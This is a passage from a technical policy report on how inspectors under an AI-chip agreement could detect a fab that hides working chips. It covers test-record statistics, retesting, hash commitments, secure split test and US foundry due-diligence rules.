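For the example chip, suppose leakage follows a bell curve with an average of 3.4 A, and 14 percent of dies exceed the 4.5 A limit, as on wafer 7. Lowering the limit to about 4.1 A would reject another 10 percent of dies. The designer might do this honestly, to sell a chip that uses less power. But if the file keeps the measurements, inspectors can apply the old limit and list every die that would have passed. They should compare the limits in each program revision and ask who approved each change. They should also check whether any test has switched from recording a number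 to recording only pass or fail, which would prevent this calculation.

To avoid arguments about motive, an agreement could count every die that meets fixed limits as a working chip, whatever grade the company gives it.

### Test times and probe contacts

A tester normally stops soon after it finds a fault, so a failed die takes much less time than a good one. In wafer 7's file, a good die takes about 92 seconds, a leakage failure 12 and a logic failure 6. If every die took the time typical of its bin, the 65 test runs would take 65 minutes in total. The whole wafer took 75 minutes, which leaves about nine seconds per run to move the wafer and lower the needles.

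If the fab relabelled a good die as a logic failure and left its test time alone, the file would contain a logic failure that took 92 seconds. If the fab shortened the time to 6 seconds, 86 seconds of the wafer's total test time would be unaccounted for. At 6.4 relabelled dies per wafer, the gap would be about nine minutes on each wafer, or 383 hours (16 days) of tester time over 2,500 wafers.

The fab could also change each wafer's recorded finish time. The tester would then appear idle for nine minutes after almost every wafer, and its job history would have to show the same pauses. Idle time has many ordinary causes, but few recur after every wafer and last just long enough to test the missing good dies. This check is weaker for faults that appear near the end of the test program, because those failures take almost as long as a pass.

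Probe contacts provide a separate count. Test floors record how often a probe card touches down because its needles wear out and need cleaning. With 64 dies and one retest, each wafer takes 65 contacts, so the declared output requires 162,500. An invented file for an untested wafer would list 65 contacts that never happened, while the omitted 101st lot would add 1,625 contacts that are missing from the declared files. That is only 1 percent of the total, so inspectors would need every retest record to be sure of the difference. Relabelling doesn't change the number of contacts, so this count can't reveal it.

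### Predicting the yield from earlier measurements

Inspectors could also use measurements from earlier in production to estimate what the yield should have been. Chan, Thor and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning based wafer sort yield prediction*, tried this at GlobalFoundries, a large contract chip maker. They took wafer acceptance measurements from more than 10,000 wafers for each of two products, then trained a separate model for each product on 90 percent of its data and tested it on the rest.

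Their method sorts wafers into those with yields above and below 70 percent, then makes a separate prediction for each group. They tried measurements taken when the wafers had only two metal layers, and a later set they call LT. The table gives the average difference between predicted and actual yield, in percentage points, with the number of test wafers in brackets. The last column shows how much of the variation between high-yield wafers the model explained (R²).

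| Product and measurements | Error above 70% yield | Error below 70% yield | Variation explained, high-yield wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, two metal layers | 0.69 (1,854) | 4.52 (20) | 15% |
| A, LT | 0.45 (250) | 6.93 (7) | 75% |
| B, two metal layers | 0.66 (995) | 6.74 (10) | 21% |
| B, LT | 0.29 (288) | 1.59 (8) | 77% |

For high-yield wafers, the errors were below one point mainly because the wafers had similar yields. The early models explained only 15 to 21 percent of the variation, so always guessing the average yield would have been almost as accurate. The small errors therefore don't show that these models could expose a ten-point understatement. The later measurements were much more informative, probably because they also reflected problems in the upper metal layers.

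The example chip's true yield of 65 percent puts it in the low-yield group, where the errors reached 6.9 points and the largest test had only 20 wafers. With errors that large, a ten-point difference on one wafer would be suspicious but not conclusive. For a lot of 25 wafers, the error in the average yield would fall to about 1.4 points if the wafers' errors were independent, and a ten-point difference would then stand out clearly. In practice the error would shrink less, because wafers in the same lot share many conditions.

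A more serious problem is the source of the training data. The model learns from past wafers whose acceptance measurements and yields are both known. If the fab had subtracted ten percentage points from every yield in the training data, the model would learn to predict the false yields, and new declarations with the same subtraction would match its predictions.

Inspectors would therefore have to train the model on wafers they had watched being tested. Ten watched lots would supply 250 wafers, far fewer than the 9,000 or more that Chan and colleagues used for each product. A simple model might still work. When Chan and colleagues cut the number of measurements from 614 to 50, the error fell from 1.75 to 1.59 points for high-yield wafers and from 2.63 to 2.00 for low-yield wafers. They also found little benefit in measuring more than the usual nine places on each wafer. The fab would still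 control the acceptance measurements, but foundries normally give their customers a copy or summary, which inspectors could compare with the fab's records.

Old data can also be a poor guide even if nobody has falsified it. The dark matter sensor team had assumed a yield of 80 percent, based on pre-production wafers, but the production yield was 93.2 percent. Most lots had similar yields, so a few unusually good lots don't explain the difference. If inspectors had approved the early figure as a baseline, the manufacturer could have understated its yield by 13 points and still matched their expectations. Inspectors would therefore also need to regularly update a baseline taken from lots they had watched.

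With a trustworthy baseline, inspectors may not need to predict each wafer's yield. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* suggests comparing the distribution of actual yields with a specified one and measuring the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, called the Kolmogorov statistic. In the example, lot yields should average 65 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about 16 percent of lots should be below 60 percent. In the fab's declarations, about 84 percent are, a gap of 68 percentage points. With 100 independent lots, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 12 points in that direction only 5 percent of the time.

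Fomin, Doinychko and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Process Optimization*, predicted the results of individual electrical tests instead of yields. Their data covered 490, 135 and 164 lots of three STMicroelectronics products and included more than 8.7 million measurements that the fab made during processing over two years. Inspectors could use similar models to check whether a lot's reported leakage fits its history. If the fab falsely reported 5.2 A instead of 3.1 A for 10 percent of the dies, the lot's average would rise by 0.21 A, or about 6 percent. To detect this, the model would have to predict the average with a smaller error than that.

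Fomin and colleagues found that models trained on one electrical test at a time tended to predict values close to the average, so their errors could look small even though they missed much of the difference between lots. Models trained on several related tests together did better. Data were also missing, because fabs measure only some dies on some wafers in selected lots. For one product, the researchers had to leave out 264 of the 306 process steps. A fab's in-process records could therefore have large gaps even if no one deleted anything.

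### Artificial wafer maps

Engineers already use generative AI models to make artificial wafer maps of rare failure patterns, because there are too few real examples to train the software that recognises them. A fab could use the same technique to produce false maps with believable scratches and edge failures, which would weaken any check based only on whether a map looks real. Inspectors could train a program to tell real maps from artificial ones, but the fab has far more real data and could refine its false maps until they passed a similar program.

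Besides a convincing map, a forged record needs measurements that fit the map, test times that fit the tester's history, and passing dies that reappear at final test. A model trained on all of the fab's records might learn these relationships too, but it couldn't change copies that a customer, an OSAT or the inspectors already held. It also couldn't change the silicon. A false map could show 30 rejects on wafer 7, but only 24 dies would have failed.

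A fab hardly needs a generative model for relabelling, because it starts with a real map and changes about a tenth of the dies. Better models would help most with completely invented files, which previously could look too regular or too random. As the models improve, inspectors should put less weight on how realistic a file looks and more on whether it agrees with evidence from outside the fab.

### How falsified test data came to light

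Chip makers have falsified test records before, though usually to make untested or faulty parts look good. In 1984, while the Pentagon was investigating the industry, the American chip maker National Semiconductor pleaded guilty to charges over military chips it had sold without doing all the required tests. Time's *Test Case* describes an inquiry into microchip suppliers that lasted more than two years and led to the indictment of a major electronics company and penalties from a federal court in San Francisco.

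Employees exposed some of the other cases. *Hughes Microelectronics*, a teaching case about a maker of military chips in the mid-1980s, describes how staff skipped tests because of pressure to ship on time. According to *The Tests*, part of the same case, about 10 percent of the chips normally failed. Two supervisors saw colleagues skip tests and falsify the paperwork.

A man named Woodbury sued Natel Engineering, another military supplier. He said he had discovered false documents for tests that nobody had performed, and he blamed the company's rapid growth (Los Angeles Times, 1991). After a federal investigation that took five and a half years, Natel pleaded guilty to two counts of fraud and agreed to pay $2.2 million (*Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty to Fraud*, Los Angeles Times, 1993).

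Customers also raised suspicions. Time reported that NASA blamed a faulty Texas Instruments microchip for delaying the launch of the space shuttle Discovery in June 1984. The Pentagon later stopped deliveries of equipment containing the company's suspect chips because it believed improper testing might have let substandard circuits reach as many as 80 defence contractors.

In a case involving mine detectors, the US Army ended a $7.3 million contract with the defence company Cubic after learning of irregularities in the tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Cubic to Pay Army $7.5 Million in Fraud Case* reports that an indictment alleged an engineer had written a test program called "FAK IT" and that he and others had recorded false scores.

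Auditors have also found bad parts by testing them. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Nonconforming Products Procured by the Defense Industrial Supply Center* (1990) describes tests of parts that the military had already accepted. From the results, the auditors projected that $171 million worth of parts had major departures from their specifications. Some suppliers had admitted falsifying test data.

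None of these accounts attributes the discovery to a statistical analysis of the test records. This doesn't prove that such an analysis would have failed, since companies in the 1980s kept much less data on each chip, and a successful forgery never becomes known. The accounts do suggest that inspectors should have a safe way to hear from employees. Under an AI agreement, an employee might be reporting on their own government, which would be much more dangerous than reporting on a supplier.

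Hiding good chips also removes customer complaints as a warning. A customer may notice when an untested chip breaks, but nobody complains about a working die that was reported as scrap. The closest example is *Making Good Wafers Look Bad* (Unger, 1999), a fictionalised ethics case about an engineer at a company that buys wafers and cuts them into chips. His manager tells him to alter the tests to make the wafers seem worse than they are, which lowers the price the company pays. He refuses and eventually loses his job. Because the case is fictionalised, it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a company can have an ordinary commercial reason to understate yield.

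### Retesting the dies

The most direct way to find out whether a reject works is to test it again. Inspectors would ideally do this after the fab hands over the wafer sort file and before anyone cuts up the wafer, while the good dies are still at their recorded positions. In the example, an average wafer has 28.8 declared rejects, and 6.4 of them would pass. Retesting all the rejects on one wafer would take less than 20 minutes.

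Some genuine rejects will also pass when retested, as the die at X 5, Y 4 did. If 2 percent did, an average wafer would have about 0.4 unexpected passes from this cause, compared with more than six from relabelling.

The fab could relabel dies on only some of the wafers, but each wafer has about 41.6 good dies at the true yield, so hiding 16,000 good dies would mean altering the records of at least 385 of the 2,500 wafers. If the fab altered only 385, those wafers would appear to have no good dies, which would attract attention. Even if nobody noticed, a random sample of 18 wafers would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

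*Machine Learning-Based Detection Method for Wafer Test Induced Defects* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to choose additional dies for retesting. Failures caused by the test equipment follow the order in which the probes visit the dies, while fabrication defects form different patterns. The method distinguished the two kinds with an average accuracy above 97 percent on data from six real products. It could help expose a fab that used dirty probe needles to make good dies fail. It would be less useful if the fab relabelled good dies as failures in the data file, because those false failures need not follow the probes' path. Inspectors should therefore still choose some wafers at random.

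Outsiders can test whole wafers if they have the right equipment. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) describes a research institute that did this for BrainScaleS, a computer built from uncut wafers of brain-inspired chips. The institute used its own wafer prober and a custom needle card. By comparing results from before, during and after assembly, its researchers could distinguish manufacturing faults from assembly faults. They had to skip some chips because the prober couldn't connect to them. Inspectors of AI chips would face the same problem, and would have to count those chips as untested rather than failed.

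Inspectors would also need the designer's test program and a suitable probe card, and they would have to check both, because a fab could supply a program with altered limits or a card that makes poor contact. They could guard against this by including dies they already knew were good and making sure those passed. They should limit the number of repeat tests, because each contact leaves a mark on the die and too many can damage it.

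A fab has few good ways to make a hidden die fail an honest retest. It could damage the die, but it would lose the working chip it was trying to hide. Its better option is to swap the die for a genuine reject before the inspectors arrive. The inspectors would therefore have to check identifiers, as they would for stored rejects.

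## Securing the records at the time of test and sharing them with inspectors

Retesting works best if the fab has already handed over its wafer maps, but companies would resist sharing a full test file for every wafer. A cryptographic commitment lets a fab fix the contents of a file now and show the file only if inspectors ask for it.

### Depositing a hash for each wafer

The commitment uses a hash function, the same tool that some makers apply to ECIDs. For wafer 7 of lot 42, the steps could be:

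1. The tester finishes the wafer at 09:29 and closes the file.
2. It adds a long random number to the file and computes a hash of the two together. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the result is 32 bytes long whatever the size of the file.
3. It sends the hash to the inspectors' computer at once, along with the lot and wafer numbers. The inspectors' computer records the time of arrival.
4. The fab keeps the file and the random number.
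5. Months later, the inspectors pick wafer 7. The fab gives them the file and the random number, and they compute the hash again and compare it with the deposit.

If someone at the fab changed the recorded bin for the die at X 6, Y 1 from 1 to 3 at noon, the new hash would not match the one from the morning. The deposits for all 2,500 wafers would take only 80,000 bytes.

The random number keeps an inspector from working out a record's contents from its hash by guessing. Suppose the fab hashed only the wafer's number and its count of good dies. The count must be between 0 and 64, so an inspector could hash all 65 possibilities and see which one matched. The inspector couldn't do this if the hash also included a random number they didn't know.

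The fab could also commit to each die separately. The tester would hash each of the 64 die records with its own random number, then hash the results in pairs to get 32 hashes, then 16, and so on down to one. It would deposit that final hash. To open the record for the die at X 5, Y 4, the fab would supply that record, its random number and six other hashes. The inspectors could recompute the deposited hash from these without learning anything about the other 63 dies.

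A deposit made on the day of the test would help with seized chips, because inspectors could ask for a chip's entry without first obtaining all the sort files. The fab might still claim to have lost the file, so an agreement would have to treat a deposit that the fab can't open as a violation. Honest corrections, such as a later retest, would need a new deposit alongside the old one.

A hash does not guarantee that the file is true. If the fab's software relabels 6.4 good dies per wafer before the tester computes the hash, the deposited hash will match the false file. Depositing the hash does constrain the fab somewhat, because it has to decide what to falsify before it knows which wafers inspectors will retest or which hidden chips will be seized.

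An unlogged wafer has no deposit. Inspectors could require every tester to number its deposits, so that a withheld file would leave a gap in the numbering, but a fab could test the omitted 101st lot on a machine the inspectors didn't know about. It could also skip wafer sort and package all 1,600 dies without testing them first. At the true yield, 560 of those packages would fail and waste 3,360 memory stacks, which a government might accept to keep the lot secret. But if a chip from that lot later surfaced, the fab couldn't claim to have declared the lot, because it couldn't produce a deposit with an old date.

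### Signing testers, sealed links and inspectors' own readers

If the site's file server computes the hash that commits the site to a test file, anyone who controls the server can edit the file before hashing it. Inspectors would therefore want to secure the data closer to the probe needles that take the measurements.

One way to secure the records is to put a signing key in a protected chip inside the tester. The tester would sign each wafer's results as it produced them, together with a hash of the test program, so that inspectors could also detect a change to the pass/fail limits. But the site's engineers load the programs and maintain the tester, so they could alter its software to make it sign false results. Even without altering the software, they could test the same faulty die 64 times, and the tester would sign 64 genuine failures for a wafer it had never tested. If the program read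 each die's fused identifier (ECID), the repeated number would reveal this, unless the die was too faulty for its ECID to be read.

A sealed data link copies everything a tester outputs without changing the tester. Inspectors would attach a recorder to the tester's output and put seals on the cable and the recorder. The connection should be one-way, since a company would worry about foreign equipment that could send commands into its factory network. This method would suit older testers that can't sign their data. It would also preserve the first result for a die that somebody later made to fail, because the recorder would copy that result before the usual summaries drop it.

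Inspectors could instead bring their own reader, a small machine that connects to a chip, reads its ECID and counts the chip. The reader doesn't depend on the fab's software, but it can't run the full test program, so it wouldn't show whether a die reported as a reject works.

| Arrangement | What it would catch | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing inside the tester | Edits made after the test | Altered tester software; repeated tests of one bad die |
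| Sealed data link | Edits on the site's servers; deleted first results | Altered tester software; a tester with no link |
| Inspectors' reader | False counts and wrong identifiers | Good dies reported as rejects; chips that never reach the reader |

A reader is probably best placed at the exit from final test, which every finished chip must pass through to leave as a declared product. At wafer sort, a sealed link would be easier to add to existing machines than a signing key. Neither would remove the need to retest some rejects.

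### Shared ledgers and chain-of-custody standards

Inspectors also need somewhere to keep the deposited hashes. If they store them on one computer, a fab accused of cheating could claim that the inspectors had altered them. A shared ledger addresses this by giving each party a copy. Each new entry includes a hash of the previous one, so if a party changed an old entry, its copy would no longer match the others.

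A ledger could also hold the fab's shipment records and the OSAT's receipts, so that software could match them automatically. This matching can't reveal a wafer lot that both companies leave out of their records.

SEMI has published several standards that cover parts of this system, including E142 for tracking dies through assembly. Vendia's *Powering Semiconductor Industry Solutions Via Blockchain* (2025), a slide presentation from a company that sells data-sharing software, describes a proposal, numbered 6504, for recording chain of custody on a distributed ledger. The other published standards are:

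| Standard | Date of version | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| T23 | April 2020 | A traceable identifier for each device, from manufacture to the finished system |
| T25 | April 2024 | Traceability by blockchain after production at the chip factory |
| T26 | September 2025 | A decentralised ledger for the whole electronics supply chain |

T25 would be of little use for checking yield, because SEMI limits it to the post-production supply chain. T26 is broader, and SEMI describes it as a system that all members of the supply chain can share, with uses such as responding to failures in the field. It is unclear how many companies had adopted either standard by late 2026, so inspectors couldn't count on finding a working ledger at a fab or OSAT.

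Under T23, the identifier shouldn't reveal the lot number, the number of devices shipped or anything else of value to hackers or competitors, as Huntley explained while T23 was still a draft. A customer who needs manufacturing data has to ask the supplier for it under a confidentiality agreement. The Tegra's ECID would break this rule because anyone with the published layout can decode it, but a hashed ECID would satisfy it. Inspectors could use such identifiers only if they had a legal right to the records behind them.

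The American industry has opposed more ambitious schemes. In October 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US industry by revenue, commented on a draft traceability framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The association called storing sensitive data in the system "a non-starter for companies" and wanted the system to hold only links to data that each company kept itself. It also asked for limits on who could query the system and how many queries they could make, because bulk queries could reveal a company's sales volume, suppliers and customers.

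A ledger of hashes fits this request quite well, because the files stay with their owners. But the association also wanted NIST to delete the proposed records for splitting, converting and modifying products, and leave them to each manufacturer's internal system. Inspectors would need those records to follow ten wafers from lot 43 into lot 43A. An agreement would therefore have to require more than the industry was willing to support as a voluntary standard.

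### Keeping a chip locked until an outsider releases a key

Commitments and ledgers make records harder to change later, but a fab can still enter false records from the start and hide working chips. Secure split test would make those hidden chips useless, because each chip stays locked until an outside party has checked its test response.

In the version by Rahman, Forte and colleagues, in *CSST* (2014), the outside party is the chip's designer:

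| Place | What happens |
|---|---|
| Fab | Each die generates a random number, stores it permanently and uses it to scramble its logic and its test output. It encrypts the number with the designer's public key. |
| Fab | The tester runs the test patterns and sends the designer each die's ECID, encrypted number and scrambled response. |
| Designer | The designer decrypts the number, works out the response that a good die with that number would give, and tells the fab which dies passed. |
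| Packaging plant | The designer sends a new random number that changes the scrambling, so the plant can't replay the fab's responses. The plant tests the packaged chips and returns the results. |
| Designer | The designer sends an unlocking key for each chip that passed. |
| Packaging plant | The plant writes each key permanently into its chip. |

The lock consists of extra logic gates placed along the chip's signal paths. Each gate either passes a signal unchanged or inverts it. The chip takes two strings of bits from its random number, A and B, and the gates all become transparent when the stored key K satisfies

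K = A ⊕ B,

where ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. If A is 1011 and B is 0110, the key is 1101. With a blank key of 0000, three of the four gates would invert their signals and the chip would calculate nonsense. Knowing K doesn't reveal A or B, and each chip has a different key.

For an inspector, the advantage is that the fab gains nothing by lying about yield. If it reported the 16,000 good dies as rejects, they would never receive keys. The 1,040 working chips in the omitted lot would not receive keys either. Earlier locking methods lacked this advantage because the fab had to unlock chips before testing them.

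The lock takes up little space. Rahman and colleagues estimated that in a design with 10 million gates, a full scrambler would add between 1.0 and 1.6 percent to the area, and that moving it behind the circuit that compresses the test output would reduce this to between 0.02 and 0.05 percent. They based these figures on 1,024-bit encryption keys, which are now considered too short, so a current design would need somewhat more area. Their evidence that the scrambling works comes from simulating 40 chips for each of two benchmark circuits, not from manufactured chips.

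In the original scheme, the fab had to contact the designer and wait for a test key for every die, which would mean 160,000 exchanges at wafer sort for the declared lots. The 2014 version sends results in batches, so with one exchange per lot there would be only 100. It also blocks an attack on the original scheme in which someone sends a known pattern through the test circuits to work out the scrambling.

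*An On-Chip Dynamically Obfuscated Wrapper for Protecting Supply Chain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) identifies further weaknesses in secure split test. The designer has to check every response from every chip, and the tester needs more storage because each chip's expected response is different. The method also covers only structural tests, which look for faults in the logic. The plant still has to run chips unlocked to sort them by speed.

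That last limitation matters more under an AI agreement than in commerce. Once a chip has its permanent key, the fab could report that the chip failed the speed test and keep it. Inspectors would have to count every unlocked chip as working until they received its remains. Zhang and colleagues propose a circuit that unlocks a chip temporarily for such tests. It derives the temporary key from a part of the chip that ages quickly, and the key stops working after a set period. They report that the circuit adds 1.4 percent to the area and 1.3 percent to the power use of their test designs. On the example chip, 1.4 percent of the area would be about 11 square millimetres.

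A government that controls the designer would know where every locking gate is and could order a second set of masks without those gates. A smaller change might be enough. If the designer's public key is part of the chip's wiring, the fab could replace it with its own key, read the hidden chips' random numbers and calculate how to unlock them. Inspectors might not find the change by opening declared chips, because the fab would use the altered masks only for hidden wafers. Inspectors would have to control the masks, or at least account for every set.

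Under a treaty, the designer couldn't be the only keyholder. If the inspectorate held the key alone, it would need the test patterns and expected responses, which are trade secrets, and it could halt a country's chip production by withholding the key. If each chip had two locks, the designer would release one key after judging the test response, and the inspectorate would release the other after adding the chip to its count, without seeing any test data. Several governments could hold parts of the inspectorate's key, so that no single government could leak or use it alone. Under any of these arrangements, the keyholders' control ends when the plant writes the keys into the chip.

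### Protecting yield and other trade secrets

A company that accepts all these measures might still refuse to let inspectors read its files. Defect patterns can reveal which process steps a fab struggles with, test limits show how much margin a designer has left in a product, and yield affects costs and prices. The Semiconductor Industry Association also warns that collecting such information in one place makes it a target for theft, and that customers who receive it may be competitors.

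If an agreement counts both wafers and chips, inspectors can work out the fab's average yield. For example, if the fab processed 2,500 wafers with 64 die sites each, or 160,000 sites in total, and the register lists 88,000 working chips, the yield is 55 percent. The agreement can still keep this figure from competitors, and it can keep confidential how yield varies from wafer to wafer and why dies fail.

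| Method | What inspectors would see | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing on site | Chosen files, in a room at the fab | The fab's computer displays false data |
| Aggregated totals | Good and failed dies per month or product | Relabelled dies disappear into the totals |
| Trusted third party | The third party's findings | A leak, or pressure from a government |
| Cryptographic proof | A total, with proof that it matches the deposits | The deposited counts are false |

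On-site viewing works well with hash deposits. Inspectors could bring their own computer, check a file against its deposited hash, run their analysis and leave the computer behind in a sealed cabinet. They would take away only a short list of findings that the company had seen. Sharing only aggregated totals would protect the company's secrets better, but inspectors could not run statistical checks on measurements and test times, so totals are too weak to use alone. A third party could run those checks on every file, but rival governments would have to agree on whom to trust, and that party would hold the secrets of every fab it examined.

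Cryptography can produce a reliable total from numbers that stay hidden. One method is the Pedersen commitment, in which the fab commits to a number v by publishing

C = gᵛhʳ.

Here g and h are public values in a form of modular arithmetic, and r is a random number that hides v. Nobody must know how to write h as a power of g, because a fab that knew could later claim a different v. Suppose wafer 7 has 40 good dies and wafer 8 has 43. Multiplying the two commitments gives

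g⁴⁰hᵃ × g⁴³hᵇ = g⁸³hᵃ⁺ᵇ,

where a and b are the random numbers for the two wafers. The fab reveals 83 and the sum a + b, and the inspectors check that these produce the combined value. They learn the total but not how many good dies each wafer had. The same multiplication works for all 2,500 wafers and the total of 88,000.

The fab would also have to prove that each hidden number is between 0 and 64. Otherwise it could enter −10 for a wafer and reduce the total. Zero-knowledge proofs can show this without revealing the number. In principle, a more elaborate proof could show that the count follows from the measurements in the deposited file and a fixed set of limits, but it would take far more computation.

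These proofs guarantee only the arithmetic. If the fab committed to 35 good dies on a wafer that had 42, the total would be wrong and the proof would still be valid. Inspectors could combine the two approaches by accepting a proof for most wafers, then opening the full records of a few chosen at random and retesting those wafers. The company would then expose the details of perhaps 20 wafers instead of 2,500.

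### What the law already requires

Governments already require some reporting from chip makers. The closest precedent is the US foundry due-diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, wrote the rule because designers could misrepresent a chip's performance to the foundry, as Sophgo allegedly did.

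Under the rule, a foundry or OSAT that exports an advanced logic chip has to presume that it is a restricted AI chip. The 2025 version gave three ways to overcome the presumption:

- A designer that the US government had approved or authorised could state the chip's performance.
- A foundry that packaged the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, could attest that the package had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
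- One of 24 approved OSATs could make the same attestation.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The bureau chose these criteria partly because of confidentiality, noting that contracts could forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file. But a foundry always knows which process it used, and it can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the process's transistor density. An 800-square-millimetre die would reach 30 billion transistors at 37.5 million per square millimetre. An agreement on AI chips could likewise base its rules on quantities that a fab can report without opening anyone's design.

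The rule also requires quarterly reports, but these contain much less than an inspector would need. For each restricted chip made for an authorised designer, the foundry reports the designer, product name, model number if known and quantity sold. For the example chip, the report might list 88,000 units of the X800 sold. The foundry doesn't have to report the 2,500 wafers or the 72,000 rejects, so an understated yield would go unnoticed. It also doesn't have to report chips made for designers on the approved list, which started with 33 companies, including Nvidia and AMD, so the reports leave out many of the chips that would matter most to an AI agreement.

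The foundry due-diligence rule's legal position was uncertain for more than a year. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had introduced the worldwide licence requirement that the foundry rule relied on. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) warned in an August letter that foundries might conclude that the foundry rule had lapsed too. He added that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and others had continued to follow it.

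The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption for foundries and OSATs and made it harder to overcome. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

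The change mainly affects designers that the US government has neither approved nor authorised. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that transistor counts from a foundry or approved OSAT are no longer enough if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese-funded front companies from dividing an AI chip into parts that each fall below the limit. Inspectors who relied on a transistor count for each package would face the same tactic.

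Authorised status will also become harder to keep after 2026. Until then, a designer can qualify through the location of its headquarters and parent company if it agrees to supply the information for the foundry's reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved this cut-off from 13 April to 31 December. After that, a designer must also have applied for approval, and its authorised status will last only 180 days from the application.

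Attempts to require more detailed data have met more resistance. The Commerce Department proposed requiring companies covered by its rule on internet-connected vehicles to submit a hardware bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that this would expose confidential information. The department dropped the requirement after feedback from industry and accepted a declaration of conformity instead.
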